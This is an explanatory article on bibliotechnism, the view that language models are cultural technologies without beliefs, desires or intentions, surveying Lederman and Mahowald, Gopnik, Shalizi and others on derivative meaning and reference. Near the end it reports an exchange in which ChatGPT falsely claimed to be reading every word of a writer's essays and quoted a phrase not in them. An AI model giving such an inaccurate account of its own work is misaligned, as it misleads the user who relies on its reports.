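# Bibliotechnism: whether language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs of their own

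## The question and the ideas it depends on

Bibliotechnism is the view that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are tools for passing on human culture, like books and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald named the view in 2024 in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* It draws on theories of how words come to mean something and of what it takes to believe or want something.

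Suppose someone types "When was Shakespeare born?" and a language model produces the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564." Do these words mean anything, and does the model believe that Shakespeare was born in 1564?

The two answers can differ. A printed biography may contain the same sentence, and the sentence is meaningful and true there, though nobody supposes that the paper believes it. But the biography has an author who believed the sentence and wrote it for that reason. The sentence on the screen has no single author; a program produced it from what a very large number of people had written about Shakespeare. How much that difference matters depends partly on what the program does.

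### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. (In practice the units are often parts of words.) The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, called the training data, most of which was written by people. At each point in a passage, the model computes probabilities for the next word, and a training procedure compares them with the actual next word. The procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. For a passage of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the aim is to reduce the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t.

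Training a language model on enough passages about Shakespeare's life adjusts its parameters so that "1564" gets a high probability after "Shakespeare was born in", without anyone entering his date of birth as a fact.

A model at this stage does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the data. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Developers of recent models also use rewards that don't require a person to judge each answer. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks which attempts succeed, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. This last kind of training bears on bibliotechnism differently from word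 prediction because, although people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, the attempts come from the model, and a successful one need not resemble anything a person wrote.

The text a user gives the finished model is called the prompt, and it is not part of the training data. The model computes a probability for each possible next word. The software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. For example, if the model gave "1564" a probability of 0.95 and "Stratford-upon-Avon" 0.03 after "Shakespeare was born in", most runs would give the year, some would give the town, and occasionally one would give something false.

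Philosophers often use an older kind of text generator, the n-gram model, as an example because it is simple enough to understand fully. It picks each word based only on the n−1 words before it, using probabilities calculated from counts in the training data. In a bigram model, where n = 2, the probability of a word w after a word v is the number of times "v w" occurs in the data divided by the number of times v occurs. If "born" occurs 1,000 times and "in" follows it 700 times, then "in" has a probability of 0.7 after "born". Once the model has produced "in", the next word depends only on how often each word follows "in" anywhere in the data, so the earlier words about Shakespeare or births have no effect.

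A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context and draws words according to how common they are, so its output is nearly always gibberish. When n is 1,000, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, the model merely copies its training data, because a run of 999 words hardly ever occurs there with two different continuations. Modern language models also take account of long stretches of preceding text, but they can do so even when that exact stretch never occurred in training. Lederman and Mahowald's argument depends on only three facts about modern models: people wrote most of what they learn from, their output doesn't just repeat that material word for word, and readers can usually understand what they produce.

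### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The word is less weighty than in ordinary speech, because a belief need not involve a creed or deep reflection. People believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, even while thinking about something else. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what sentences with the same meaning have in common. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. One person can hope for, doubt or fear what another believes.

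Desires, like beliefs, have propositions as their objects, but the two are usually distinguished by how they relate to the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this as a difference in direction of fit, meaning that beliefs should conform to the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to conform to it. Someone who believes that it is raining on a dry day is mistaken, while someone who wants rain on a dry day lacks what they want but has made no mistake. An intention is closer to action than either a belief or a desire. On one common account, a person who believes that doing something would bring about a result, wants that result and has no stronger desire against it will typically form an intention to do it.

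Beliefs, desires and intentions will go by the name of "attitudes" from here on, and an "agent" is anything that has them. (The software industry uses "agent" for a model that operates tools, which is a different matter.)

Attitudes explain behaviour only in combination. Someone who believes it is raining will fetch an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep the rain off and want to stay dry. So a single action or sentence never establishes a single belief. When a librarian is asked when Shakespeare was born and answers "1564", we explain the answer by a belief about the date, a wish to help and an intention to answer. This explanation is useful because it covers more than the one answer. It also leads us to expect that the librarian will say Shakespeare was alive in 1600, and will notice the misprint in a book that puts his birth in 1654. The same belief can even help explain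 a lie, since a librarian who wanted to mislead us would give a different year. The question about the model is whether it has anything that explains its outputs in this way.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Many hold that a believer must have an inner representation of what it believes that plays the right part in its reasoning and action. Interpretationists hold that a system has attitudes such as beliefs if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well, however it works internally. A few philosophers, called eliminativists, think that beliefs will turn out not to exist even in people. If they are right, bibliotechnists are correct that models have no beliefs, but this would not distinguish models from the people who use them.

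None of these positions equates having attitudes with being conscious. Most of a person's beliefs are out of mind at any given moment, and some attitudes may never come to mind. If speaking a language involves knowing its grammar, for instance, then speakers believe many rules they could not state. Some philosophers, however, including John Searle, have argued that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious. Someone who accepts this view and is sure that models are not conscious can conclude that they have no beliefs, but anyone else needs a further argument to reach that conclusion.

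Whether a model has beliefs is also a separate question from whether it is intelligent. As Lederman and Mahowald remark, many philosophical views hold that rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. On those views, a model could have them without being intelligent. The relation between belief and understanding language is less clear. A dog seems able to want its dinner, and to believe that the dinner is in the kitchen, without understanding a sentence of English. But Donald Davidson, himself an interpretationist, argued that creatures without language have no beliefs. Even on his view, showing that something understands language and showing what it believes would be separate tasks, though the first could not be finished without the second.

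### Words, occurrences and reference

If someone writes "Shakespeare" on a blackboard five times, the board contains one word and five occurrences of it. Philosophers call these occurrences "tokens", but "occurrence" is safer here because engineers use "token" for the pieces of text that a model processes. Sentences have occurrences too. The distinction matters because everyone agrees that the English sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has a meaning, but people dispute whether a particular occurrence of it is meaningful when a language model produced it, or only has the same shape as occurrences that are.

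Reference is the relation between a name and the thing it names. In Lederman and Mahowald's usage, every expression that refers has a meaning, but many meaningful expressions, such as "because", do not refer. For simplicity, they count only proper names as referring.

The verb "refer" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can describe something a person does, as in "Marlowe was referring to Queen Elizabeth", or a property of words, as in "the name on the title page refers to Shakespeare". The two uses are connected, but which explains the other is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) lists it first: do words refer because speakers use them to refer, or can speakers use them that way because the words already refer? Bibliotechnists deny that a model is an agent, so they will not say that it refers to Shakespeare in the way that Marlowe referred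 to the Queen. They can still say that the name "Shakespeare" in its output refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call such reference derivative, meaning that it comes from earlier human uses of the name.

That idea depends on the causal theory of names, which explains how people use names to refer to things. According to this theory, someone first gives a name to a person or thing, typically one in front of them. Others pick up the name from that speaker, and others from them. Each later use refers to the original bearer because a chain of uses leads back to the first naming, even if the speaker doesn't know who the earlier links were. Saul Kripke, Peter Geach and Keith Donnellan developed the theory at about the same time. In lectures at Princeton in 1970, Kripke objected to the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind, because speakers often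 have no such description. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, but they still refer to him when they ask who Feynman was.

The theory needs refinement because people can make mistakes in passing a name along the chain, and a name can come to refer to something new even though the first naming hasn't changed. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, answers that a name is usually tied to its bearer many times, in encounters after the first naming.

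If the causal theory is right, a model's sentence can be about Shakespeare even though the model never met him, just as ours can. This depends on whether the chain of speakers and writers that began with the poet four centuries ago continues through the training data to the screen, and whether a computer can be the right sort of link in it. But the theory also raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks that models have no attitudes. The encyclopedia's entry on reference describes a person who has heard of Napoleon and gives his name to a hedgehog in the garden. The person got the name from the old chain, but it now refers to the hedgehog because, on Kripke's account, the person intended to name the animal. Continuing to use an old name may require very little of the user, but giving it a new referent seems to require an intention, which is an attitude.

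### The two claims of bibliotechnism

With these terms in place the definition is short. Lederman and Mahowald give bibliotechnism two commitments:

1. Language models are cultural technologies, that is, tools that let people use information which other people have produced.
2. Language models do not have beliefs, desires or intentions.

The first claim comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, who compare models to libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that the second claim goes further than Gopnik's position, and their discussion depends mostly on it. They formed the name "bibliotechnism" from the Greek words for "book" and "skill".

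The two claims are separable, and the title of their paper suggests how. A librarian passes on what other people have written, as a library does, but also has beliefs. Models could likewise have attitudes while adding nothing to human knowledge. The reverse is also possible. A weather station has no attitudes, but it produces information that no person had before. Evidence that a model had discovered something new would therefore count only against the first claim, and evidence of stable beliefs only against the second.

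Lederman and Mahowald, who named bibliotechnism, both defend it and raise a problem for it. In the first half of their paper, they answer the objection that a mere copying device could not produce new and meaningful sentences. They argue that it could, and that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" can mean what it seems to mean even if the model has no attitudes. The problem they raise in the second half is that models can invent a name and apparently use it to refer to something. If models have attitudes, the standard account of how people introduce names covers the case. If they have none, then either that account needs a substantial change or the new names, contrary to appearances, do not refer to anything.

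Lederman and Mahowald conclude that this is some evidence that models have attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand attitudes. Their February 2024 preprint reached that conclusion differently, by arguing that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have attitudes. The published version treats the invented names as evidence in their own right, then presents interpretationism as an independently attractive theory that fits them. However, they are sceptical that models are conscious or sentient, and they have some sympathy for a defence of bibliotechnism that accepts their account of most generated text but denies that the invented names mean anything.

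## The view that language models are cultural technologies

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed in 2022 that language models are cultural technologies. She made the case in essays for *The Wall Street Journal* and the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science. She put the idea more briefly in a later essay, *Stone Soup AI*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. In her view, a language model belongs with writing, print, pictures, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia, and people are wrong to think of it as an individual intelligent agent comparable to a human being.

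Gopnik's reason for denying that models are agents comes from child development. She set it out with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), and the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises their argument in *Large language models are cultural technologies* (2025). A learner has to infer the world's hidden structure from what reaches the senses, and the same observations usually fit several structures. For example, a child who flips two switches together and sees a lamp come on doesn't know whether it takes both until she flips them one at a time. A model trained on text gets what people wrote down after such experiments, but cannot run the experiments itself. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik conclude that models are good at passing on what people know and poor at finding out anything new, and they support this with experiments on tool use in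 children and models.

### A library that keeps no books

Lederman and Mahowald credit the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang with the idea that prompting a model is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and then sampling from the text that follows them.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has worked out a technical version of this. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, starts with a deliberately rough account of how a model picks the next word. Take the most recent stretch of text, find similar stretches in the training data, see which words followed them, and draw a word from that distribution. Closer matches can count for more. If K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the current text x is to a passage xᵢ in the data, then the probability of a word w is

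P(w | x) = (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the passages that w follows) ÷ (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over all passages).

Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Suppose the prompt is "The author of Hamlet was born in", which never occurs in the data. The two closest passages are "Shakespeare was born in", followed by "1564", with a similarity of 8, and "Ben Jonson was born in", followed by "1572", with a similarity of 2. The next word will be "1564" with probability 8/10 and "1572" with probability 2/10, so one output in five will be false even though every sentence in the data was true.

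Shalizi then corrects the rough account. A finished model can't search its training data because it doesn't keep that data, which would take far more memory than its parameters do. Instead, training adjusts the parameters so that similar contexts lead to similar predictions. The operation called "attention" does compute a weighted average like the one above, but over the pieces of text the model is currently processing.

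*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang 2023) compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, which saves space by discarding detail and so, unlike a library, keeps only an approximation of the original. The essay begins with a German construction company whose photocopier altered a floor plan in 2013. Three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13, because the machine saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of the image only once. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT likewise retains much of the information on the Web but not the exact wording, so users get a paraphrase where a search engine would give them a quotation. Errors in such a copy are hard to notice because the wrong figures are as legible as the right ones.

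Shalizi also seems to have given Gopnik's view its nickname, "Gopnikism". In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, Shalizi (2025) says he thinks he coined it in late 2022 or early 2023 but may have got it from Farrell, who is fairly sure he got it from Shalizi. The same essay gives the clearest definition of "cultural technology". All technologies are cultural in the sense that people learn them from other people, but Shalizi reserves the term for those that change how people pass things on, as writing, printing and sound recording did. By this definition, a language model is a cultural technology, but a steam engine is not, however much it changed society.

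### Prices, covering letters and other summaries

The best-known statement of the view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which Farrell, Gopnik and Shalizi wrote with the sociologist James Evans and published in *Science* in March 2025. They compare models to print and libraries, and also to markets, bureaucracies and elections, which they call social technologies.

They argue that these all make large and complicated things usable by summarising them. Nobody can know everything that matters to an economy or everything that voters want, but people can use a price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product. Such summaries are "lossy", meaning that they leave things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. People then act on the summary, and their actions can change the thing it summarises.

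The argument about prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose that a frost in Brazil kills part of the coffee crop and the wholesale price rises from $4 to $5 a kilo. A café owner in Leeds who has never heard of the frost buys less coffee or charges more for a cup, which is roughly what she would have done if she had known about it. The price conveys something that growers and shippers knew, but almost none of the detail. She can't tell from the price whether a crop failed or people in Korea started drinking more coffee. If the growers pollute a river and nobody makes them pay for it, the price doesn't reflect the damage.

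Suppose someone applying for a job at the café asks a language model for a covering letter. Farrell and colleagues use this example, and say that the applicant is really dealing, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's outputs during training. He benefits from conventions that nobody taught him, much as the café owner benefited from growers' knowledge of the frost. He can't reconstruct the earlier letters from his own, although Shalizi notes that someone with access to the model and its data can estimate which texts affected an output most. The model will also do best with what most letters have in common, because training aims for good predictions on average and sacrifices some accuracy in rare cases, so an applicant who has spent ten years as a lighthouse keeper may get a worse letter. If enough applicants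 use models, employers will come to expect such letters, and some of the letters may end up in later models' training data.

The comparison is illuminating but inexact. The price of coffee changes as people trade, and anyone who thinks it is too low can profit by buying. A model's mistakes create no such incentive, and developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals because of the cost. More important for the question of beliefs, a price is one number, the same for every buyer, whereas a model produces different text for every prompt and responds to further questions about that text. If the applicant asks why the letter leaves out his last job, he'll get a reply that fits the letter. Nobody attributes beliefs to a price, partly because doing so would predict nothing that we can't already learn from the number. A model has much more behaviour to predict, and the comparison doesn't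 show whether attributing beliefs to the model would help to predict that behaviour.

### Three claims that go under one name

People who call language models cultural technologies may be making any of these claims:

1. The best way to study models is through their effects on how people share knowledge and organise their affairs.
2. Models only pass on what people have already found out.
3. Models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

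None of these claims follows from the others. An economist can study how newspapers affect elections without any opinion on what the editors believe. Even if Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik are right that models get all their knowledge secondhand, that alone doesn't show that models have no beliefs, because a librarian who adds nothing to human knowledge still has beliefs.

The main claim in the *Science* article is about how to study models. Farrell and colleagues want social scientists to examine whether models will make culture more uniform, who will profit from them and which institutions could restrain them, as earlier scholars did for markets and the press. They think the comparison with print is a reason to consider models more important, because advances in printing contributed to the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

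On their account, a model can reorganise what people have written as well as summarise it, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors, whereas a library catalogue only summarises. They also expect that models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual has seen. Gopnik's work with Yiu and Kosoy comes closer to the claim that models only transmit what people have written, but as Farrell reports it, the three argue for sharp limits on useful innovation and don't say that it is impossible.

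The article's wording on attitudes varies. Farrell and colleagues first write that people should not view large models "primarily as intelligent agents", which allows that a model could be an agent in some secondary respect. Later they drop the qualification and say that language models are no more agents than card catalogues or the Web were. They also say that models produce falsehoods because models have no conception of truth and falsity. Since believing something is roughly taking it to be true, this claim comes close to denying that models have beliefs.

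But they use "intelligent agent" in a demanding sense. They describe such agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, building new models of it, revising these as evidence comes in, and then devising new goals. Humans do all of this, but it is much less clear that spiders do, and Lederman and Mahowald count spiders among the animals that have beliefs and desires. A language model could therefore have attitudes without being an intelligent agent in the sense of the *Science* article.

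A month after the *Science* article appeared, Shalizi, a prominent Gopnikist, wrote that models "aren't agents with beliefs, desires and intentions" and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. He warned readers not to blame his co-authors for what he said. Lederman and Mahowald had already made the same denial the second half of bibliotechnism, which they describe as Gopnik's idea developed in their own direction. Neither Gopnik's short statement nor the *Science* article puts it in those terms.

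Shalizi gives a statistical argument for this view. Developers fit a language model to human text so that its output has the same distribution, and a prompt selects part of that distribution. Telling a model to "be an agent" therefore only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, without making it an agent.

Shalizi is right that agent-like text isn't enough to show that a model is an agent. An actor can read out a murderer's confession without having killed anyone. But his argument describes what a model computes, and that may not rule out also describing the model as having beliefs. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, the laws of physics are presumably enough to predict what people do, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. The argument also fits some kinds of training better than others. Shalizi accepts in a footnote that reinforcement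 learning from human feedback partly trains a model towards a different distribution from that of the original text. Training that rewards successful attempts at mathematics or programming can move a model even further from the original distribution.

### How the view has developed since 2025

By August 2025 Farrell was describing Gopnikism as one of four ways to think of language models as cultural technologies, in an essay that compares them without deciding which is right. One alternative, which he calls interactionism, draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber and focuses on the people who read models' output. Stories change as they pass from person to person until they suit human expectations. People expect speech to come from someone who means it, so they tend to hear a speaker in a model's output even if there isn't one. Structuralists, among whom Farrell counts the literary scholar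 Leif Weatherby, think of language as a system whose most important properties don't depend on anyone's intentions or on the things that words describe. In their view, a model produces culture without intending anything, and much human culture also comes from impersonal systems.

The fourth approach comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, who describe a chatbot as playing roles. They give the example of twenty questions. A person who plays the game fairly thinks of an object first and then answers questions about it. A model needn't choose an object at the start. It produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until the last question. Shanahan doesn't think it's very useful at present to say that models have beliefs, except casually. But he allows that the line between playing a role and really having a character may blur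 once such systems act in the world.

These approaches give "cultural technology" a wider meaning than Gopnik's own short statement does. Gopnik's examples are mostly ways of accessing information. The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2025), describing the view that Farrell and his co-authors share, says that cultural technologies both transmit and enact patterns of behaviour. A book of etiquette transmits polite behaviour, but a chatbot that responds politely also enacts it. This wider meaning moves the category some way towards things that agents do.

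Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They say that existing AI systems, like markets and bureaucracies, lack anything that one could reasonably call intentionality. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, as a belief can be about Napoleon, while in ordinary use it suggests having purposes. In either sense, they are denying something that attitudes require, but they do so in passing and give no separate argument for it.

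Most of the essay is about who gains and who loses when people rely on simplified pictures of the world. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. This helped honest traders, but the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into a poor lot to raise its grade. The farmers struggled to explain how a system that looked purely technical was cheating them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over language models, whose internal simplifications are even harder to inspect. They say they are not testing their approach scientifically against accounts that predict human-level AI. The essay therefore supports the usefulness of studying models as social technologies more than it supports any claim about what models lack.

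Developers now connect language models to tools that let them search the Web, run programs or send messages. Farrell and Shalizi mention these "AI agents" only briefly, as things that organisations use. They report that Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government applied models and AI agents to open-ended tasks, often very badly, and that a Pentagon official wants staff to use agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. They reject the idea that agents could replace officials by carrying out a leader's orders exactly, since officials must constantly weigh goals that have no common measure. They also cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. If that holds generally, it would be harder to explain a model's behaviour by stable goals, but not impossible, since people are often inconsistent too.

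Evans has gone further in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026). He and his coauthors still say that AI systems are better understood as a cultural and social technology than as humanlike minds, but they call the same model both an instrument for reading culture and a "new actor rewriting it". They admit to a mild tension, which they say they keep deliberately. They use models as instruments for predicting culture, but also treat them as a distinct technology whose effects on human life nobody can infer from how well it imitates people. Calling a model an actor doesn't commit them to saying that it has attitudes, since sociologists can call a company an actor without deciding whether it has beliefs. But they no longer treat a model as something that people merely consult.

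Tool use also challenges Gopnik's original argument, which relied on models having no direct contact with the world. When a model runs a program and gets an error message, no person wrote that message in reply to it. A Gopnikist can answer that a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from the error. That answer is weaker when developers use the results of such attempts in further training.

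### Can a cultural technology also be an agent?

The most obvious objection to bibliotechnism is that whether something transmits culture has little to do with whether it has beliefs. Teachers, scribes and librarians all transmit culture, and all of them have beliefs.

We can infer little about whether something has beliefs about what it says from the fact that it transmits culture. A medieval scribe who knew no Greek could still pass on a Greek text by copying it. He had many beliefs, but none about what the text said, so his beliefs don't explain its content. A teacher explaining photosynthesis also passes on other people's discoveries, but her beliefs about plants do explain her words, especially when a pupil asks something the textbook doesn't cover. To find out whether a model resembles the teacher, we would have to look at how it produces its answers and how it responds to new questions.

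Farrell and colleagues suggest why people would mistake a cultural technology for an agent. Storytellers have always passed on information by inventing characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". People also talk as if markets and states wanted things. In his August essay, Farrell cites the anthropologist Scott Atran's argument that human minds are so quick to detect agents that they find them in clouds and in the wind. This gives us good reason to distrust the first impression that a chatbot is someone. However, we are just as quick to see an agent when we meet a dog or another person, and then we are right. Because we would see an agent whether or not there was one, this explanation doesn't settle whether a chatbot is an agent.

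The comparisons with markets and card catalogues don't answer the objection either. Under Farrell's newsletter post announcing the *Science* article, one reader complained that the article picks out some past technologies and asserts, without evidence, that models resemble them. Shalizi's definition partly meets the complaint, since it says what makes a technology cultural. But something can change how people pass things on and also have beliefs, as scribes did. Someone who began with teachers and translators, rather than catalogues and prices, could conclude that models do have attitudes.

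Farrell and colleagues claim that present language models lack the abilities of an agent, such as checking their picture of the world against experience and forming goals of their own. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not acquire these abilities one day, since human brains have them. A language model that did acquire them would still be trained on human text and would still give people access to what others had written, so it would be both a cultural technology and an agent.

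## How new text could inherit its meaning from human text

A photocopy of a page from a biography of Shakespeare means what the page means. The copier doesn't need beliefs about Shakespeare, because the biographer had them and the machine reproduced her words. If language models only reproduced passages from their training data, bibliotechnists could explain the meaning of their output in the same way. But models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. Someone who asks for a limerick about Shakespeare's tax returns will understand the result, even though it isn't a copy of an existing poem. If the model has no beliefs or other attitudes, it isn't obvious where the limerick gets its meaning.

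Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic meaning from derivative meaning. An occurrence of a word has basic meaning if an agent produces it directly, as when a biographer writes the name "Shakespeare" in a manuscript. The same name in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, and refers to the poet because a suitable causal chain connects it to the manuscript. They stipulate that only agents produce basic meaning. Bibliotechnists deny that models are agents, so they have to say that generated text has derivative meaning or none.

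This chain is separate from the one in the causal theory of names, which connects the biographer to Shakespeare, and a photocopied "Shakespeare" depends on both chains.

### From a photocopier to a random word generator

Copying can preserve meaning even when nobody intends to copy anything. Suppose a page blows out of a book and into a faulty photocopier, which starts making copies. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the names on the copies still refer to the people the author wrote about. The sentences keep their meaning too, because the machine copies them whole.

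They draw the same conclusion about an n-gram model with a very large n. Although it calculates probabilities, it only reproduces its data, as a photocopier would.

The unigram model, which ignores context, is a more difficult case. Lederman and Mahowald picture it as repeatedly copying a word chosen at random from its data. Each word in the output is therefore like a photocopied word, and if the model copies "Shakespeare" from a biography of the poet, the name refers to him. But most of the strings are gibberish, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that even a string that looks like a sensible sentence has no meaning as a whole, because it arose by chance.

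Some invented figures show the size of the fluke. Suppose that "Shakespeare" makes up 10⁻⁵ of all the words in the data, "was" 10⁻², "born" 10⁻⁴, "in" 2 × 10⁻² and "1564" 10⁻⁷. The model draws each word independently, so the probability that five draws in a row produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × (2 × 10⁻²) × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰,

or about twice in 10²⁰ tries. A trained language model that had got as far as "Shakespeare was born in" might well give "1564" a probability of 0.95.

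However, the small probability can't be what makes the unigram's sentence meaningless, because language models also give almost every particular long sentence a tiny probability. If each of twenty words has a probability of 0.3 given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, yet it's no accident that the sentence makes sense.

To inherit meaning from human text, the output must depend on what people wrote. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the data contains 10¹² words, including a thousand sentences that say Shakespeare was born in 1564, and that someone changes the year to 1565 in all of them. At the frequency above, "1564" occurs 100,000 times in the data, so the change lowers its frequency, and the unigram model's chance of producing the original sentence, by 1 per cent. A language model trained on the altered data would start giving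 the year as 1565. Or suppose that someone shuffles all the words in the data. The unigram model would stay the same because it only uses the counts, but a language model trained on the shuffled text would produce shuffled text.

In an even less likely accident, the unigram model draws all five words, in order, from the same sentence in its data. With a thousand such sentences, the probability is 10³ × (10⁻¹²)⁵, or 10⁻⁵⁷. The output would copy a person's sentence word for word, but Lederman and Mahowald still count it as a fluke. They compare the unigram model's sentences to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. In their terms, the sentence lacks the "glue" that binds words together, because how people combined these words had no influence on how the model combined them.

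Lederman and Mahowald rely on intuition here, and the comparison with sand may not persuade readers who feel that a sentence with the right words in the right order has a meaning, however it got there. But their conclusion about language models doesn't depend on this intuition. If words that inherit their meanings can form a meaningful sentence by luck, they can certainly do so when a model combines them in a way it learned from human text.

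The bigram model falls between these cases. It may produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "Shakespeare" affects the choice of "plays" only through "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that short phrases from such a model may be meaningful but that longer sentences probably are not. In their preprint, they also call it much more of a borderline case than the unigram model. It is hard to see how it could be anything else, because the links between words get longer gradually as n increases from 2 to 1,000, and no particular n looks like the point at which the strings become meaningful.

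None of these models shows how a sentence can be both new and meaningful. To show this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that uses a database to find the names in a sentence, then replaces each one with a name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had thought of it before, but it is clearly meaningful.

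Although the new sentence is not a copy of an existing one, it takes "Plato" from an occurrence in the data and its other words and structure from the sentence about Shakespeare. The program preserves the structure because it only replaces names with other names. Like the unigram model, it picks words at random, but here chance only decides which name fills the gap, not whether the sentence is coherent.

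### Causal sensitivity

The name-swapping program suggests that a new sentence can have derivative meaning if two things come from human text: the words, and whatever makes them fit together. Lederman and Mahowald explain the second of these by what they call causal sensitivity. A model is causally sensitive to a property of its data if its output has that property because the data has it. They give a rough test, in which P can be any property:

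1. If the data had P, would the model reliably produce output that has P?
2. If the data did not have P, would the model reliably produce output that does not have P?

If P is grammatical structure and the name-swapping program's data is its input sentence, the program passes both parts of the test. A unigram model fails the first part because it turns well-formed text into gibberish. A machine that printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564" whatever its input would fail the second. Lederman and Mahowald say that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity, but they treat it as good evidence.

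The test compares inputs with outputs, however crude the mechanism between them. A photocopier responds to features of the ink, not to words, but it reliably produces words when given words and doesn't otherwise. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about n-gram models trained on letters. A unigram model would only produce letters in proportion to how common they are, but a 10-gram model might reliably produce real words. Those words would then have derivative meaning, although the model had only processed letters.

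This is relevant because language models process pieces of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that software usually chooses the pieces for efficiency. It merges letters that often occur together, such as "ee" and "ea", whether or not the result is a unit of meaning. They infer that models lose the information about which expressions mean something, and argue from this that models can't have the beliefs and intentions which, in their view, meaning requires. But a photocopier has no information about which marks are words either. If meaning can be derivative at all, it depends on whether the system reliably produces English words, as language models do.

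### From grammar to intelligibility

Lederman and Mahowald argue that grammaticality, which the name-swapping program preserves, is too weak a property for the test. Their example, from a 2018 study by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, is "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Replacing words with others of the same grammatical category can produce sentences like this. Names can usually replace one another without turning a sentence into nonsense, but most nouns and verbs can't. A model could therefore be causally sensitive to grammaticality, and take every word from human text, without producing any meaningful sentences.

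In their preprint, Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. An occurrence of a string is intelligible in English if and only if someone could understand an occurrence of that string in line with the conventions of English. A sentence from a physics journal is intelligible even though most people can't follow it, because somebody could. They note that a sentence with minor grammatical mistakes can be intelligible too.

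A string can be intelligible without being meaningful. If the wind forms "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand, the string is intelligible, because people understand it when someone writes it in a book. But the marks in the sand have no meaning, because they have no connection with anyone who used those words. A generated sentence is meaningful only if its words come from human text and it is intelligible because that text was.

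Language models seem to meet this condition. Lederman and Mahowald observe that nearly everything modern models produce is intelligible, which satisfies the first part of the test. For the second part, they say that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They don't report an experiment, but the claim is hard to doubt because training adjusts a model to match its data. They conclude that models can produce new sentences with derivative meaning. They think the rest of their argument would still hold if intelligibility were replaced with another property, such as the coherence of a whole passage.

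This account allows for false output. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible, and it is false because of what it means. Answering questions about Shakespeare's birth with gibberish would be some evidence that a model was not causally sensitive to intelligibility, but giving a wrong date would not.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that complaints about false output tend to assume that the output has a meaning. They discuss an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and began to suspect that it wasn't reading them. ChatGPT answered that it was reading every word, and quoted a phrase about Instagram that wasn't in her essay. Guinzburg could object that the quotation was false only if the answer made a claim about her essay.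 Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that she was treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, which people can also do with meaningless text. Her objection therefore shows that it is natural to think the output has a meaning, but doesn't prove that it does.

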